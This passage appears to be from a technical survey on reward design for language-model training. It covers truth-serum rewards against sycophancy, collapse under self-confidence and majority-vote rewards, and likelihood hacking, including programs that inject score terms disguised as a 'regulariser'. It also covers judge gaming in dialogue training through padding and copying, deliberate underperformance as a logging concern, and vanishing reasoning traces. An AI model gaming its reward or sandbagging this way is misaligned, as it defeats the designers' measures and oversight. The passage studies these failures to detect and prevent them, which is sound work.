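The main experiment trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100. The share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The table gives the changes in percentage points for this reward and several alternatives.

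| Reward | Answers that flip | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct labels | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum (no predictions) | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |

The incentive theory does not explain these results well. The prediction score does not depend on the response's own answer, apart from a small effect through the group average, yet rewarding it alone produced most of the improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be responsible, because it states that surprisingly common answers receive higher rewards. The robust variant has the strongest guarantee of the three mechanisms, since it makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of at least three, but it made sycophancy worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra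 reward for rare answers causes the improvement, but one run per setting is too little evidence to confirm this.

The method also transferred unevenly. On the same kind of question, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models changed little. A Phi-3 model improved, but later in training it collapsed onto one answer, and the researchers used labels to select an earlier checkpoint. In conversations with repeated pushback, all five models held their position for longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them. Where labels are available, supervised training on synthetic examples is the better choice, because it reduced flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

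### Rewarding a model's own confidence

A single model can also generate its own reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards. In the table, $y$ is a sampled response, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution for the next token at position $t$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Failure in training |
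|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Token entropy | Average of $-H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |
| Log-probability | Average of $\log\pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Probability | Product of $\pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short responses |
| Majority vote (test-time RL) | 1 if the answer is the group's most common, 0 otherwise | Gradual decline |

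Some of these formulas resemble the likelihood rewards for a reference answer, but the guarantee for the log score does not carry over. A proper scoring rule needs an outcome that the report cannot influence. Here the model draws the outcome from its own distribution. If it gives answer $a$ a probability of $p(a)$ and earns the log-probability of an answer it samples, its expected reward is

$$\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)=-H(p),$$

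whatever the truth is. A model that believes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 earns −0.61 by keeping these probabilities. It earns 0 by becoming certain of A, and also 0 by becoming certain of B. As in Oesterheld and colleagues' world of self-fulfilling predictions, certainty pays. A stated confidence that a verifier later tests does not have this problem.

A majority vote creates the same incentive. With three samples and two possible answers, one of which has probability $p$, the average reward is $1-p(1-p)$. This is $p^2-p$, the convex curve behind the Brier score, plus 1. It is lowest at $p=0.5$ and reaches 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. The average policy-gradient update follows the slope of this curve, so training makes the more likely answer to each problem even more likely.

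### What sharpening can achieve

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening, which it defines as making a model more likely to give the responses it is most certain of. This can help when the model is more certain of better responses, but finding the best ones takes many samples. Training then removes the need to search for them each time the model is used.

He and colleagues prove that a policy rewarded for matching the majority vote converges to the answer that was most common at the start, as long as the majority does not change. The proof assumes that each training step fully maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the current policy. The odds of the majority answer then grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ per step. With $\beta=1$, a majority answer with probability 0.60 rises to 0.80 and then to 0.92. Actual training moves only part of the way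 to the maximum at each step.

For a single problem, sharpening therefore cannot do better than a majority vote over the untrained model's answers. Suppose that the untrained model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 60 of 100 two-option problems, and with probability 0.3 on the other 40. A single sampled answer is right 48% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model is right on the first 60 problems and wrong on the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. This improves on sampling once, but a majority vote would have given about the same accuracy without training.

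Experiments on single problems mostly fit this account. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 problems, using log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely response was correct on only three of them. Sharpening on one problem can still improve accuracy on others. After training on any one of six problems where the favoured answer was mostly wrong, the model correctly answered two unseen problems it had previously got wrong.

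### Early gains and later collapse

When trained with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the same model at first improved at least as fast as it did with true labels. Accuracy then fell while the vote reward kept rising. He et al. varied temperature, batch size, regularisation and the number of samples, but performance eventually degraded under nearly all settings. The most stable combination remained stable for about 1,000 steps.

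Each extra token lowers the probability of a response, so using that probability as the reward favours short responses. If the reward is the average log-probability per token, a model can raise it by padding the response with predictable tokens. For example, if a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 300 tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.13.

With majority voting as the reward, the model remained stable over 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it learned to exploit the reward and collapsed. Even when the initial majority answer was wrong on almost all of 32 training problems, training improved results on two competition tests. Majority voting is therefore safer for adapting a model to a small set of test questions than for general training.

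Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the number of problems matters. In Ding's model, the log-odds of one answer to problem $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem and $v$ is common to all of them, such as a general bias towards one answer. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives a contribution from every problem. More problems slow down the separate sharpening of each and leave more time for a small common bias to grow. If the bias grows large enough, it overturns the minority answers, and the model ends up answering every problem the same way.

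With three samples per problem, a problem amplifies the common bias when its answer probability is between 0.21 and 0.79, and dampens it outside this range. In Ding's simulations, the threshold for collapse is $\lambda^2NG\approx2.6$, where $N$ is the number of problems and $G$ measures how far they are from leaving the range. For example, at $\lambda=0.1$, collapse requires about 370 problems if the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for its preferred answers, and about 1,900 if it starts at 0.7. Above 0.79, a small bias dies out however many problems there are.

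In October 2026, Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer. Removing the common direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. But predictions based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, partly because training changes how the problems affect one another.

Ding tried to remedy this with a bonus for using all answers equally often across a batch. Combined with pressure to be certain about each problem, the bonus approximates a reward for mutual information between problems and answers, so giving every problem the same answer no longer maximizes the reward. In the Transformer, the bonus stopped that collapse, but another followed along a different common direction unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell. The models that answered according to the number of letters failed in the same way, because their answers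 varied from claim to claim but depended on the wrong feature.

He and colleagues had more success with Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and solutions are easier to check than to find. They let the model judge its own solutions and used the verdict as the reward. Unlike a reward based only on confidence, this verdict is constrained by arithmetic. The model first learned to exploit its own judging, but the accuracy of its verdicts then recovered, and the share of problems it solved correctly kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

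### Likelihood inflation in instruction following

Freezing the scorer does not solve the problem if the policy still chooses the text that the scorer evaluates. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give a clear example. Their prompts combine a request with constraints that software can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A verifier can confirm that a response meets the constraint but not that it answers the request. They therefore added a bonus for responses that a frozen copy of the starting model finds likely given the request alone:

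$$0.1\times\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

The bonus applied only if the response met at least one constraint. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with quality rated from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
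| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier + likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Verifier + bonus within limits | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The likelihood bonus raised the log-likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68, but the responses became long and repetitive, and quality fell to 1.91. The share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 71% to 18%. Most of the loss in quality also occurs with the verifier alone, which produced short, unlikely responses that neglected the request. Adding the bonus replaced these with long, predictable responses that were slightly worse.

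The bonus was only about 0.02 at the average log-likelihood before training and about 0.05 at the average after training, while the verifier's part of the reward goes up to 1. But when all the attempts in a group meet the constraints equally well, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation.

The version with limits, called CALIF, gives a bonus only to responses whose likelihood falls within a set range. To set the range before training, Yoon and colleagues sample one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone, then compute the likelihood of both given the request alone. A new response gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood lies between these two values and it meets at least one constraint. Below the range it receives only the verifier's reward, and above the range it receives no reward.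 Removing the upper limit lowered quality from 4.01 to 3.51, and removing the lower limit reduced it to 2.16. Across five model configurations, CALIF raised the share of prompts with all constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept average quality at 4.6, compared with 4.5 before training. Training with the verifier alone raised the share to 44.9% but reduced quality to 3.0.

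## Testing a reward for gaming

The likelihood bonus for instruction following came from a frozen model and had a weight of only 0.1, yet training against it produced long, repetitive text. Three checks can help a designer find such a weakness before training: confirming that the scored number is a real probability, comparing the policy's text with text that predicts nothing, and rewriting answers to see whether the score changes as it should. These checks are less thorough than training at finding exploits, so the designer also has to watch the run itself.

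### Checking that the score is a probability

The guarantee for the log score requires probabilities that add up to one, as a language model's token probabilities automatically do. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* that this condition can fail when the policy itself writes the code that computes the probability.

A probabilistic program is code that describes a statistical model. It might draw a coin's bias from a prior distribution and then state how the flips depend on that bias. An inference engine runs the program and computes the probability that the program assigns to the observed data. The logarithm of that probability is the reward. Ideally, a language model trained on this reward learns to write programs that describe the data well. However, the usual languages for such programs let the author alter the reward.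 An "observe" statement adds the log-probability of a data point, while a "score" statement adds any number the author chooses.

A program can abuse even "observe" by counting the same data point twice. Suppose it predicts a measurement with a normal distribution of standard deviation 0.1. The density at the mean is 3.99, so a measurement there adds $\log 3.99=1.38$ to the score. Observing it again doubles this to 2.77, although the prediction is no better. Double counting squares the density, which then integrates to 2.82 instead of 1. This raises the score only where the density exceeds 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the squared density integrates to 0.28 and the second observation lowers the score. Double counting a fair coin flip also lowers the score, because heads and tails each get a probability of 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

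Karwowski and colleagues say that a program $p$ hacks the likelihood if, for some setting of its inputs,

$$\int Z_p(y)\,dy\neq 1,$$

where $Z_p(y)$ is the density that the program reports for data $y$, and a sum replaces the integral for discrete data. The definition includes totals below one, such as the doubled coin, even though these would cost the policy reward.

Researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write programs for sets of three coin flips, scoring 800 programs per training step. Three flips have only eight possible outcomes, so the researchers could add up the probabilities a program gave to all of them. An honest program that assigns equal probability to every possible coin bias gives 1/4 each to all heads and all tails and 1/12 to each of the other six sequences, for a total of 1. One of the model's programs added a constant of 9.21 to its log score, which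 multiplies every probability, and therefore the total, by about 10,000.

In each of the two training runs, a check of eight programs at step 5 found one whose probabilities did not sum to 1. A program that assigns valid probabilities cannot receive a reward above zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, but the highest rewards reached the cap of 20. Every program with a reward above 3 contained an injected score term, sometimes named something like "regulariser" or "smoothness". One of these programs also observed the flips twice, but this did not change its reward because the extra observation used a distribution with density 1 at both outcomes. Double counting therefore did not drive the hacking in these runs, although it illustrates the problem clearly.

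The prompt listed the score-injecting construct among those allowed, and one exploit appeared in the first batch, so the model needed little training to find it. Exploits stayed rare. In one run, 64 of about 17,500 valid programs earned a positive reward, and in the other, 42 of about 17,000 did. Both runs lasted fewer than 30 steps, which is too short to tell whether hacking would have become dominant.

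The remedy is a restricted language with three rules. A program must observe each data point exactly once, using an "observe" statement, and can then use the value freely. It may not add arbitrary score terms. It may observe data only under normalised distributions, which rules out adding two densities together. Under these rules, the reported probability is a product of conditional probabilities, one per data point. Each conditional probability sums to 1 over its data point, so summing from the last data point to the first gives a total of 1 for every program in the language. The expected log score again equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, so the program with the highest expected score is the most accurate one.

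Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers on this basis. The one for PyMC, a Python library, rejected all 20 exploits in a selected set and accepted the single honest program they tried. Of 37,339 valid programs from their training runs, 116 had earned a positive reward, and the checker rejected all of them. The stricter checker, for the language Stan, was used in a 12-step training run and penalised eight of 4,800 programs. Five of these only mentioned the banned construct in a comment, while the other three edited the score or branched on the data. Exhaustive checks of sampled programs found a wrong total in 11 of 961 from runs without a gate, and in none of 638 from runs gated by the Stan checker or an LLM judge.

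The PyMC checker cannot be complete, because Python code can modify its own objects while it runs. The restrictions also exclude some legitimate work. When a language model translated 1,163 published Stan models, 62% needed no change or only a mechanical one. The most common obstacle was a prior that does not integrate to one.

The same check applies to rewards for text. For prompts with a few possible answers, a designer can exponentiate the reward for each answer and add up the results. A total other than 1 is harmless if it is the same for every attempt, because the baseline removes it, but it is a problem if the policy can change it. Averaging the log-probability over tokens lets the policy change the total. In the earlier example of a one-token answer and a four-token answer that are equally likely, an honest report gives a total of $0.5+0.5^{1/4}=1.34$. Reporting a probability of 0.8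 for the short answer raises the total to 1.47 and maximizes the expected reward.

### Comparing with text that predicts nothing

A normalised likelihood can still rise for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as when text in the scorer's prompt copies a nearby passage or shows the scorer the right format. In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (May 2026), Daniel Ranard measured how much of the reward such shortcuts could explain.

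For each of the benchmark's 1,363 equations, a frozen scorer is given the equation completed with a model's forecast, then the beginning of the same equation again, and it assigns a probability to the true ending. This layout encourages the scorer to copy the forecast. The likelihood lift is the true ending's average log-probability per token after the forecast, minus its average under a control. Each token's log-probability is clipped at −2, so the lift is not a proper scoring rule.

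The basic control replaces the forecast with an equally long passage from just before the equation. All nine model settings beat this control under both scorers. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, the lift was 0.201 for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, 0.184 for Claude Opus 4.7 at medium effort and 0.108 for GPT-5.4 nano at high effort. With Kimi K2.6, the respective figures were 0.170, 0.153 and 0.076.

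An empty prompt would have been too weak a control. In one of the published examples, a GPT-5.5 forecast raised the score by 0.288 over an empty prompt, but the nearby text raised it by 0.321. In a pilot, the nearby text did not help when it was put in the slot meant for the forecast, so Ranard gave it to the scorer as ordinary preceding text. A control should be presented in the form that scores highest, since training would push a policy toward that form.

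The table shows stronger controls for GPT-5.5 at high effort, with Qwen3-8B as the scorer. The fine-tuned control covers 220 endings from 25 papers, and the other rows cover 731 endings from 74 papers.

| What the scorer receives | Gain over an empty prompt | Forecast's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Equally long context | 0.096 | 0.202 |
| Three times as much context | 0.164 | 0.134 |
| Context, with a scorer fine-tuned on context alone | 0.200 | 0.082 |
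| GPT-5.5 forecast | 0.298 | – |
| The true ending | 0.569 | −0.271 |

For the fine-tuned control, Ranard trained the scorer on other papers to predict endings without any forecast. A policy can change only the scorer's input, whereas fine-tuning changes the scorer's weights and is generally more flexible. So if forecasts still beat this control, the reward probably reflects more than context and format. GPT-5.5's forecasts beat it by more than six standard errors, though the control captured about 70% of their gain over an empty prompt on the same endings. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did not beat it, so a policy of that strength might earn as much reward from a shortcut as from forecasting.

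The result also depends on which function of the likelihood the reward uses. Without clipping, GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts made the true endings less likely than equally long context did, by 0.048 to 0.089 per token under Qwen3-8B. When a forecast matches the first few tokens of the true ending, the scorer assigns high probability to the forecast's next token, so the true token gets a very low probability if it differs. In a toy example where the true ending was $X+A+B$, the equivalent forecast $X+B+A$ gave an average log-probability of −0.71 per token, against −0.01 for an exact forecast. A designer should therefore run the controls with the same function that training will use.

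On longer references, 661 passages of mixed prose and mathematics from 40 papers, forecasts helped mainly with the beginning of the passage, and a scorer trained on context was harder to beat. Ranard then fine-tuned a scorer to use forecasts. It beat the context-trained scorer under the clipped score, most clearly on short openings, but not under the unclipped score.

No model in this study trained on the reward, and the controls cover only text that contains no forecast. A policy might combine a forecast with phrases that happen to prime this scorer, or find strange strings that affect the scorer in ways ordinary fine-tuning would not reproduce. The score for the true ending gives some reassurance, because text without information about an ending should not regularly score close to it, but it is not a strict upper limit. Testing these attacks would require optimising text against the frozen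 scorer.

### Rewriting answers and scoring them again

Controls test whether text without a prediction can earn the reward. Another test alters real answers in ways whose correct effect on the score is known. Xu and colleagues did this systematically for metrics that compare a candidate text with a reference.

The tests changed texts in two ways. Degradations remove information and should lower the score. Examples include deleting every other sentence, cutting the text to a tenth of its length, reversing its verdict or substituting an answer to another task. Manipulations alter the text without adding information, for example by appending fixed filler sentences, rephrasing, or making every claim more positive, more hedged or more extreme, so they should not raise the score. There were 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests across seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers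 to questions.

The test covered four types of metric, including LLM judges, which rated the candidate directly, and GEM, a token-likelihood metric. GEM is the log-likelihood gain described in earlier sections, with the candidate in place of the trace and the reference text in place of the reference answer.

The other two metrics use a language model to estimate a form of mutual information. In the full-text version, the model judges whether the candidate and the reference describe the same item, then repeats the comparison with an unrelated reference. The score is the first result minus the second. The statement-level version splits both references into single claims, and the model judges whether the candidate supports each one.

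| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Failed degradation tests (of 37) | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges (four models) | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| Token likelihood (GEM) | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Full-text mutual information | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level mutual information | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The direct judges agreed most with people and were also the easiest to fool. The choice of language model does not explain why they were so easy to fool. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a direct judge, but none when it answered the questions in the mutual-information metrics.

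Subtracting the score for an unrelated reference helps because generic text tends to support claims on any topic. Suppose a review supports six of the ten claims in its own reference and one of ten in an unrelated one, for a difference of 0.5. If filler made the review appear to support one more claim in each reference, the difference would still be 0.5. A judge given only the longer review might rate it higher.

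A metric passes a manipulation test if its average score does not rise significantly, so even a noisy metric can pass easily, and one that output random numbers would pass almost every time. The full-text metric passed all 30 manipulation tests but failed to detect 15 of the 37 degradations, so it may have passed partly because it is insensitive. The statement-level metric is more convincing because it did well on both kinds of test.

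Five of the token-likelihood metric's seven failures came from reviews for one machine-learning conference. Rephrasing those reviews raised the metric's score by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues suggest that their rephrasing prompt, which allowed changes to the text's organisation, made the reviews easier to match with the reference.

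Such tests also assume that rewriting an answer adds no information, which is doubtful when a capable model does it. In one degradation, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new answer from the question alone. On medical questions, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings by 1.18 standard deviations and GPT-5-mini's by 1.01. Some of that rise may be deserved, since Haiku could have supplied correct facts that the original answer lacked.

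*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) applies a proper scoring rule to the content of a text. In the course it studies, students review each other's homework, and the instructor's review serves as the reference. A language model extracts a list of points, such as a common mistake, from the instructor's reviews of one problem. It then records whether each review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or does not mention it. The prior for each point is its frequency in the instructor's reviews.

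One of the rules gives the highest scores to surprising correct claims. Suppose 20% of the submissions contain a certain mistake. The scores below are scaled so that a student who knows only this base rate expects 0.5 whatever they write.

| The review states | Mistake present | Mistake absent |
|---|---|---|
| There is a mistake | 1 | 0.375 |
| There is no mistake | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing about it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

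A student who guesses without reading the homework gains nothing over saying nothing, and filler matches none of the points. The rule assumes that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or has no information beyond the base rate, so it ignores hedges such as "probably". Wu and Hartline found that these scores agreed better with the instructor's grades for the reviews than conventional scoring rules applied to the students' numerical ratings did. The scores also agreed better with students' overall course grades than the instructor's review grades did. According to Xu and colleagues, Lu and coauthors optimised textual scoring rules of this kind in 2025 to agree with human ratings. The rule is proper only with respect to the extracted points. If the language model extracts those points incorrectly, the rule scores something other than what the student wrote.

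### How far a robustness guarantee reaches

Mutual-information metrics have a theoretical reason to resist manipulation. By the data-processing inequality, rewriting a candidate $X$ without access to the reference $Y$ cannot increase the information it contains about $Y$. A real metric $S$ only estimates this information, and Xu and colleagues show what the estimation error costs. Let $\sigma$ be a way of rewriting, and suppose that the expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mutual information for every $\sigma$ in some class, including the one that leaves the text alone. Then

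$$\mathbb{E}[S(\sigma(X),Y)]\le I(\sigma(X);Y)+\varepsilon\le I(X;Y)+\varepsilon\le\mathbb{E}[S(X,Y)]+2\varepsilon.$$

The outer inequalities apply the error bound to the rewritten and the original text, and the middle one is the data-processing inequality. For example, if the original text carries 0.40 nats of information and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, its score might be as low as 0.35. A rewritten version with the same information might score as high as 0.45, so rewriting can gain up to 0.10, or $2\varepsilon$. A change that destroys more than $2\varepsilon$ of information always lowers the expected score.

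$\varepsilon$ is the largest error over the whole class of rewritings, so it tends to grow with the size of the class. With six fixed perturbations, the class is small and a designer can measure how the score responds. In training, the class includes every text the policy can write, and training reinforces those with high scores, including those whose scores are too high. Suppose the errors for different ways of writing are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest error among six is about 0.025 on average, and among 10,000 it is about 0.077. The problem is probably worse in practice, because training moves the policy towards unusual texts on which the metric was never accurate.

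The bound also does not measure whether a text is true. A text that reverses every verdict in a predictable way carries as much information as the original, just as two models with swapped labels do in peer prediction. The full-text metric did not detect reversed verdicts on two of the three peer-review datasets.

Xu and colleagues recommend adaptive tests, in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score without adding information. An easier approximation is to draw several hundred answers per prompt from the untrained policy, keep the highest-scoring ones, and have people compare them with ordinary answers. If the top scores rise with the number of samples while people's preference for those answers levels off or falls, training will probably widen the gap between score and preference.

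### A judge that passed its checks

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) give an example of a reward that looked acceptable in advance but failed in training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next turn in everyday conversations. A copy of the same model scored each prediction on how close it was in meaning to the real reply and how much of the reply's information it contained.

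They chose these two criteria by measuring agreement between raters. On 50 examples, Claude Opus 4.5's scores on both had correlations above 0.5 with human ratings, and on 100 examples the smaller judge's scores had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's. They dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because the correlations were only about 0.35.

The table shows the average log-probability of real replies after training. It also shows how often two human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one across 100 conversations. Replies as good as a person's would win about half the time.

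| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Log-likelihood reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75 |

Meanwhile, the judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. Reasoning helped the model satisfy the judge but made its replies less like people's. Under the log-likelihood reward (the one-sample log reward described earlier), reasoning improved the prediction of real replies. This reward's lead over supervised fine-tuning in the human comparison is within sampling error.

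The log-probability column needs care because two of the methods trained directly on that quantity, so their advantage there is unsurprising. Even without gaming, a reward for correctness can also leave references much less likely than the log reward does, as the binary reward did in the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. In the dialogue study, the human comparison is decisive because the judge-trained models did not win once.

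The exploits were easy to recognise. The models wrote long monologues, repeated details of the conversation, asked needless questions, offered several alternative replies in parentheses and copied recent turns word for word. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the model found others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a similar failure with a judge that rated how human a reply sounded. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange, and the researchers trained their own judge instead.

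### What to log during training

A designer could detect most of these failures early by recording more than the average reward. The table lists useful measurements, all of which should come from a fixed set of prompts that the model does not train on.

| What to log | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward in each batch, and total probability over a small set of answers | A log-probability above 0, or a total that drifts away from 1 | The policy can change the scale of the score |
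| Reward from the training scorer and from an unrelated frozen scorer | The training scorer's reward rises alone | The policy is exploiting one scorer, or a self-scoring policy has only become a better reader |
| Reference likelihood with the trace and without it | The gain grows because the likelihood without a trace falls | The baseline has become worse |
| Lead over equally long context | The reward rises but the lead does not | The text copies or primes instead of predicting |
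| Length, share of distinct two-token sequences, overlap with the prompt | A steep change in either direction | Padding, repetition, copying or traces that have shrunk to nothing |
| Likelihood of real references, if a judge supplies the reward | It falls while the judge's score rises | Possible gaming, which a human comparison can confirm |
| Accuracy on a few hundred checked answers, next to stated confidence | Calibration improves while accuracy falls | The model fails on purpose and predicts its failure |
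| Spread of the main reward within each group | Close to zero for most prompts | A small bonus now decides the updates |

Someone also has to read the outputs, starting with those that received the highest rewards. In the first run of the coin-flip experiment, fewer than 0.4% of valid programs had a positive reward. A random sample of ten would have included one less than 4% of the time, while sorting by reward would have put them all at the top.

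If a warning sign appears, penalizing the particular trick may only lead the model to another one, as happened in the dialogue experiment. Where possible, it is more reliable to remove the means of gaming the reward. The restricted programming language does this by excluding every program whose total probability differs from one, including exploits that nobody has found yet. No such language exists for ordinary text, so a designer may have to change the scorer or the function of the likelihood used as the reward, then restart training from an earlier checkpoint.

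At least one measurement should stay out of both the reward and the choice of checkpoints. If a designer adds the second scorer to the reward, or keeps the checkpoint it rates highest, the policy will begin to make errors that this scorer also rates highly, and the scorer's agreement will no longer be independent evidence.

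## Checking what happens to the written reasoning

A model can pass every check on its score and still stop reasoning, if thinking doesn't raise the reward enough to survive training. It can also keep writing reasoning that looks relevant but has little to do with its answer. Neither problem has to show up in a reward that depends only on the answer distribution and the reference, because that reward is the same for any two traces that lead to the same distribution. A designer therefore has to examine the traces as well as the reward.

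### What thinking is worth

Economists have a model for paying people to find things out. In the example of Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, a portfolio manager hires an analyst to research a company. The manager announces a scoring rule, and the analyst chooses how much effort to make, observes something, and reports a belief. Let $c_k$ be the cost of effort level $k$, and $q$ the belief that the analyst holds after the research. Under a proper rule with the convex curve $G$, the analyst chooses the effort that maximises

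$$\mathbb{E}_k[G(q)]-c_k.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the manager loses nothing by considering only proper rules. Choosing among those rules is harder because the manager doesn't know the analyst's costs. The researchers' algorithm learns a good rule from repeated dealings, but its total shortfall over $T$ rounds can grow as fast as $T^{2/3}$. At that rate, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

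For a reasoning model, the trace takes the place of the research. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5 before thinking, and gives one of them 0.9 after a trace. Its expected reward rises from −0.25 to −0.09 under the Brier score, a gain of 0.16, and from −0.69 to −0.33 under the log score, a gain of 0.37. With a length penalty of 0.001 per token, the trace raises the net expected reward only if it is shorter than 160 tokens under the Brier score or about 370 under the log score. The log score also gives the model a stronger incentive to check its answer, since going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 0.27 under the log score but only 0.08 under the Brier score.

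Without a length penalty, extra tokens don't directly reduce the reward, but they make learning noisier. The policy gradient applies an attempt's advantage to all of its tokens, whether or not they affected the answer. If every token adds the same amount of independent noise, a trace of 900 tokens produces three times as much noise as a trace of 100. Training may therefore favor a short trace that it can improve more reliably over a long one that helps a little.

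Designers can raise the value of thinking by multiplying the whole score by a larger constant, unless the score is capped. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the Brier score, written as one minus the squared error, offers a gain of 0.16 in the example. The zero-one score, which gives 1 when the likelier answer turns out to be right, offers 0.40, because thinking raises the model's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9. No rule within these limits does better. A model that skips the thinking can always give a report it might have made afterwards, such as 0.9. If this report scores $a$ when it points to the right answer and $b$ when it points to the wrong one, the thinking model expects $0.9a+0.1b$ and the copying model expects $0.5a+0.5b$. Thinking therefore gains at most $0.4(a-b)$, which cannot exceed 0.4.

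The zero-one score is not strictly proper, but an equal mixture of it and the Brier score is strictly proper and still offers 0.28. The zero-one score gives no reward for thinking that leaves the best guess unchanged. If the model starts at 0.2 and thinking moves it to 0.1 or 0.4, "no" remains the better guess and the expected score stays at 0.8. A better rule would put the kink in its curve at the starting belief of 0.2, as the homework-review rule in *Elicitation GPT* does. According to Chen and colleagues, in 2022 Hartline and coauthors worked out rules that maximise effort across several independent yes-or-no questions.

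The log score is essentially the only proper scoring rule that needs just the probability of the reference answer, which makes other proper rules hard to use when that answer is long. In practice, a designer can therefore adjust only the log score's weight relative to the length penalty.

### When traces disappear

When reference answers are long, even a slightly useful trace should be worth producing under the log score. If a trace made each token of a 200-token proof just 1% more probable, the reward would rise by 2 nats. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that traces almost vanished during training on long answers. The table gives average trace lengths in tokens, including formatting markers, which account for about 5 tokens even when there is no reasoning.

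| Model and data | Before training | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 470 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 225 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 | 14 | 59 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 84 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 381 | 429 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 437 | 340 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 533 | 481 |

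On proofs, where the log reward only matched fine-tuning without traces, Llama's average log-probability was −1.1124 per token whether computed from one trace or averaged over 32, so it evidently no longer mattered which trace the model had written. The probability reward kept traces long on proofs only because it barely changed the model there. On general instructions, where it did change the models, it too shortened their traces.

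On the short-answer mathematics problems, traces became shorter early in training under the log reward and then recovered. This early shortening did not occur under the binary and probability rewards. Reasoning clearly helps on these problems. Llama got 43% of the MATH problems right after training with the log reward, compared with 14% after fine-tuning without traces.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to a correlation that exists before training. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and found that, within a problem, the reference tended to have a lower log-probability after longer traces. On proofs, the correlation was slightly positive when they pooled all the problems, but clearly negative when they averaged the correlations from each problem. The per-problem average is the relevant figure because the baseline compares attempts at the same prompt. Raw probabilities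 did not show the correlation, since nearly all of them were close to zero.

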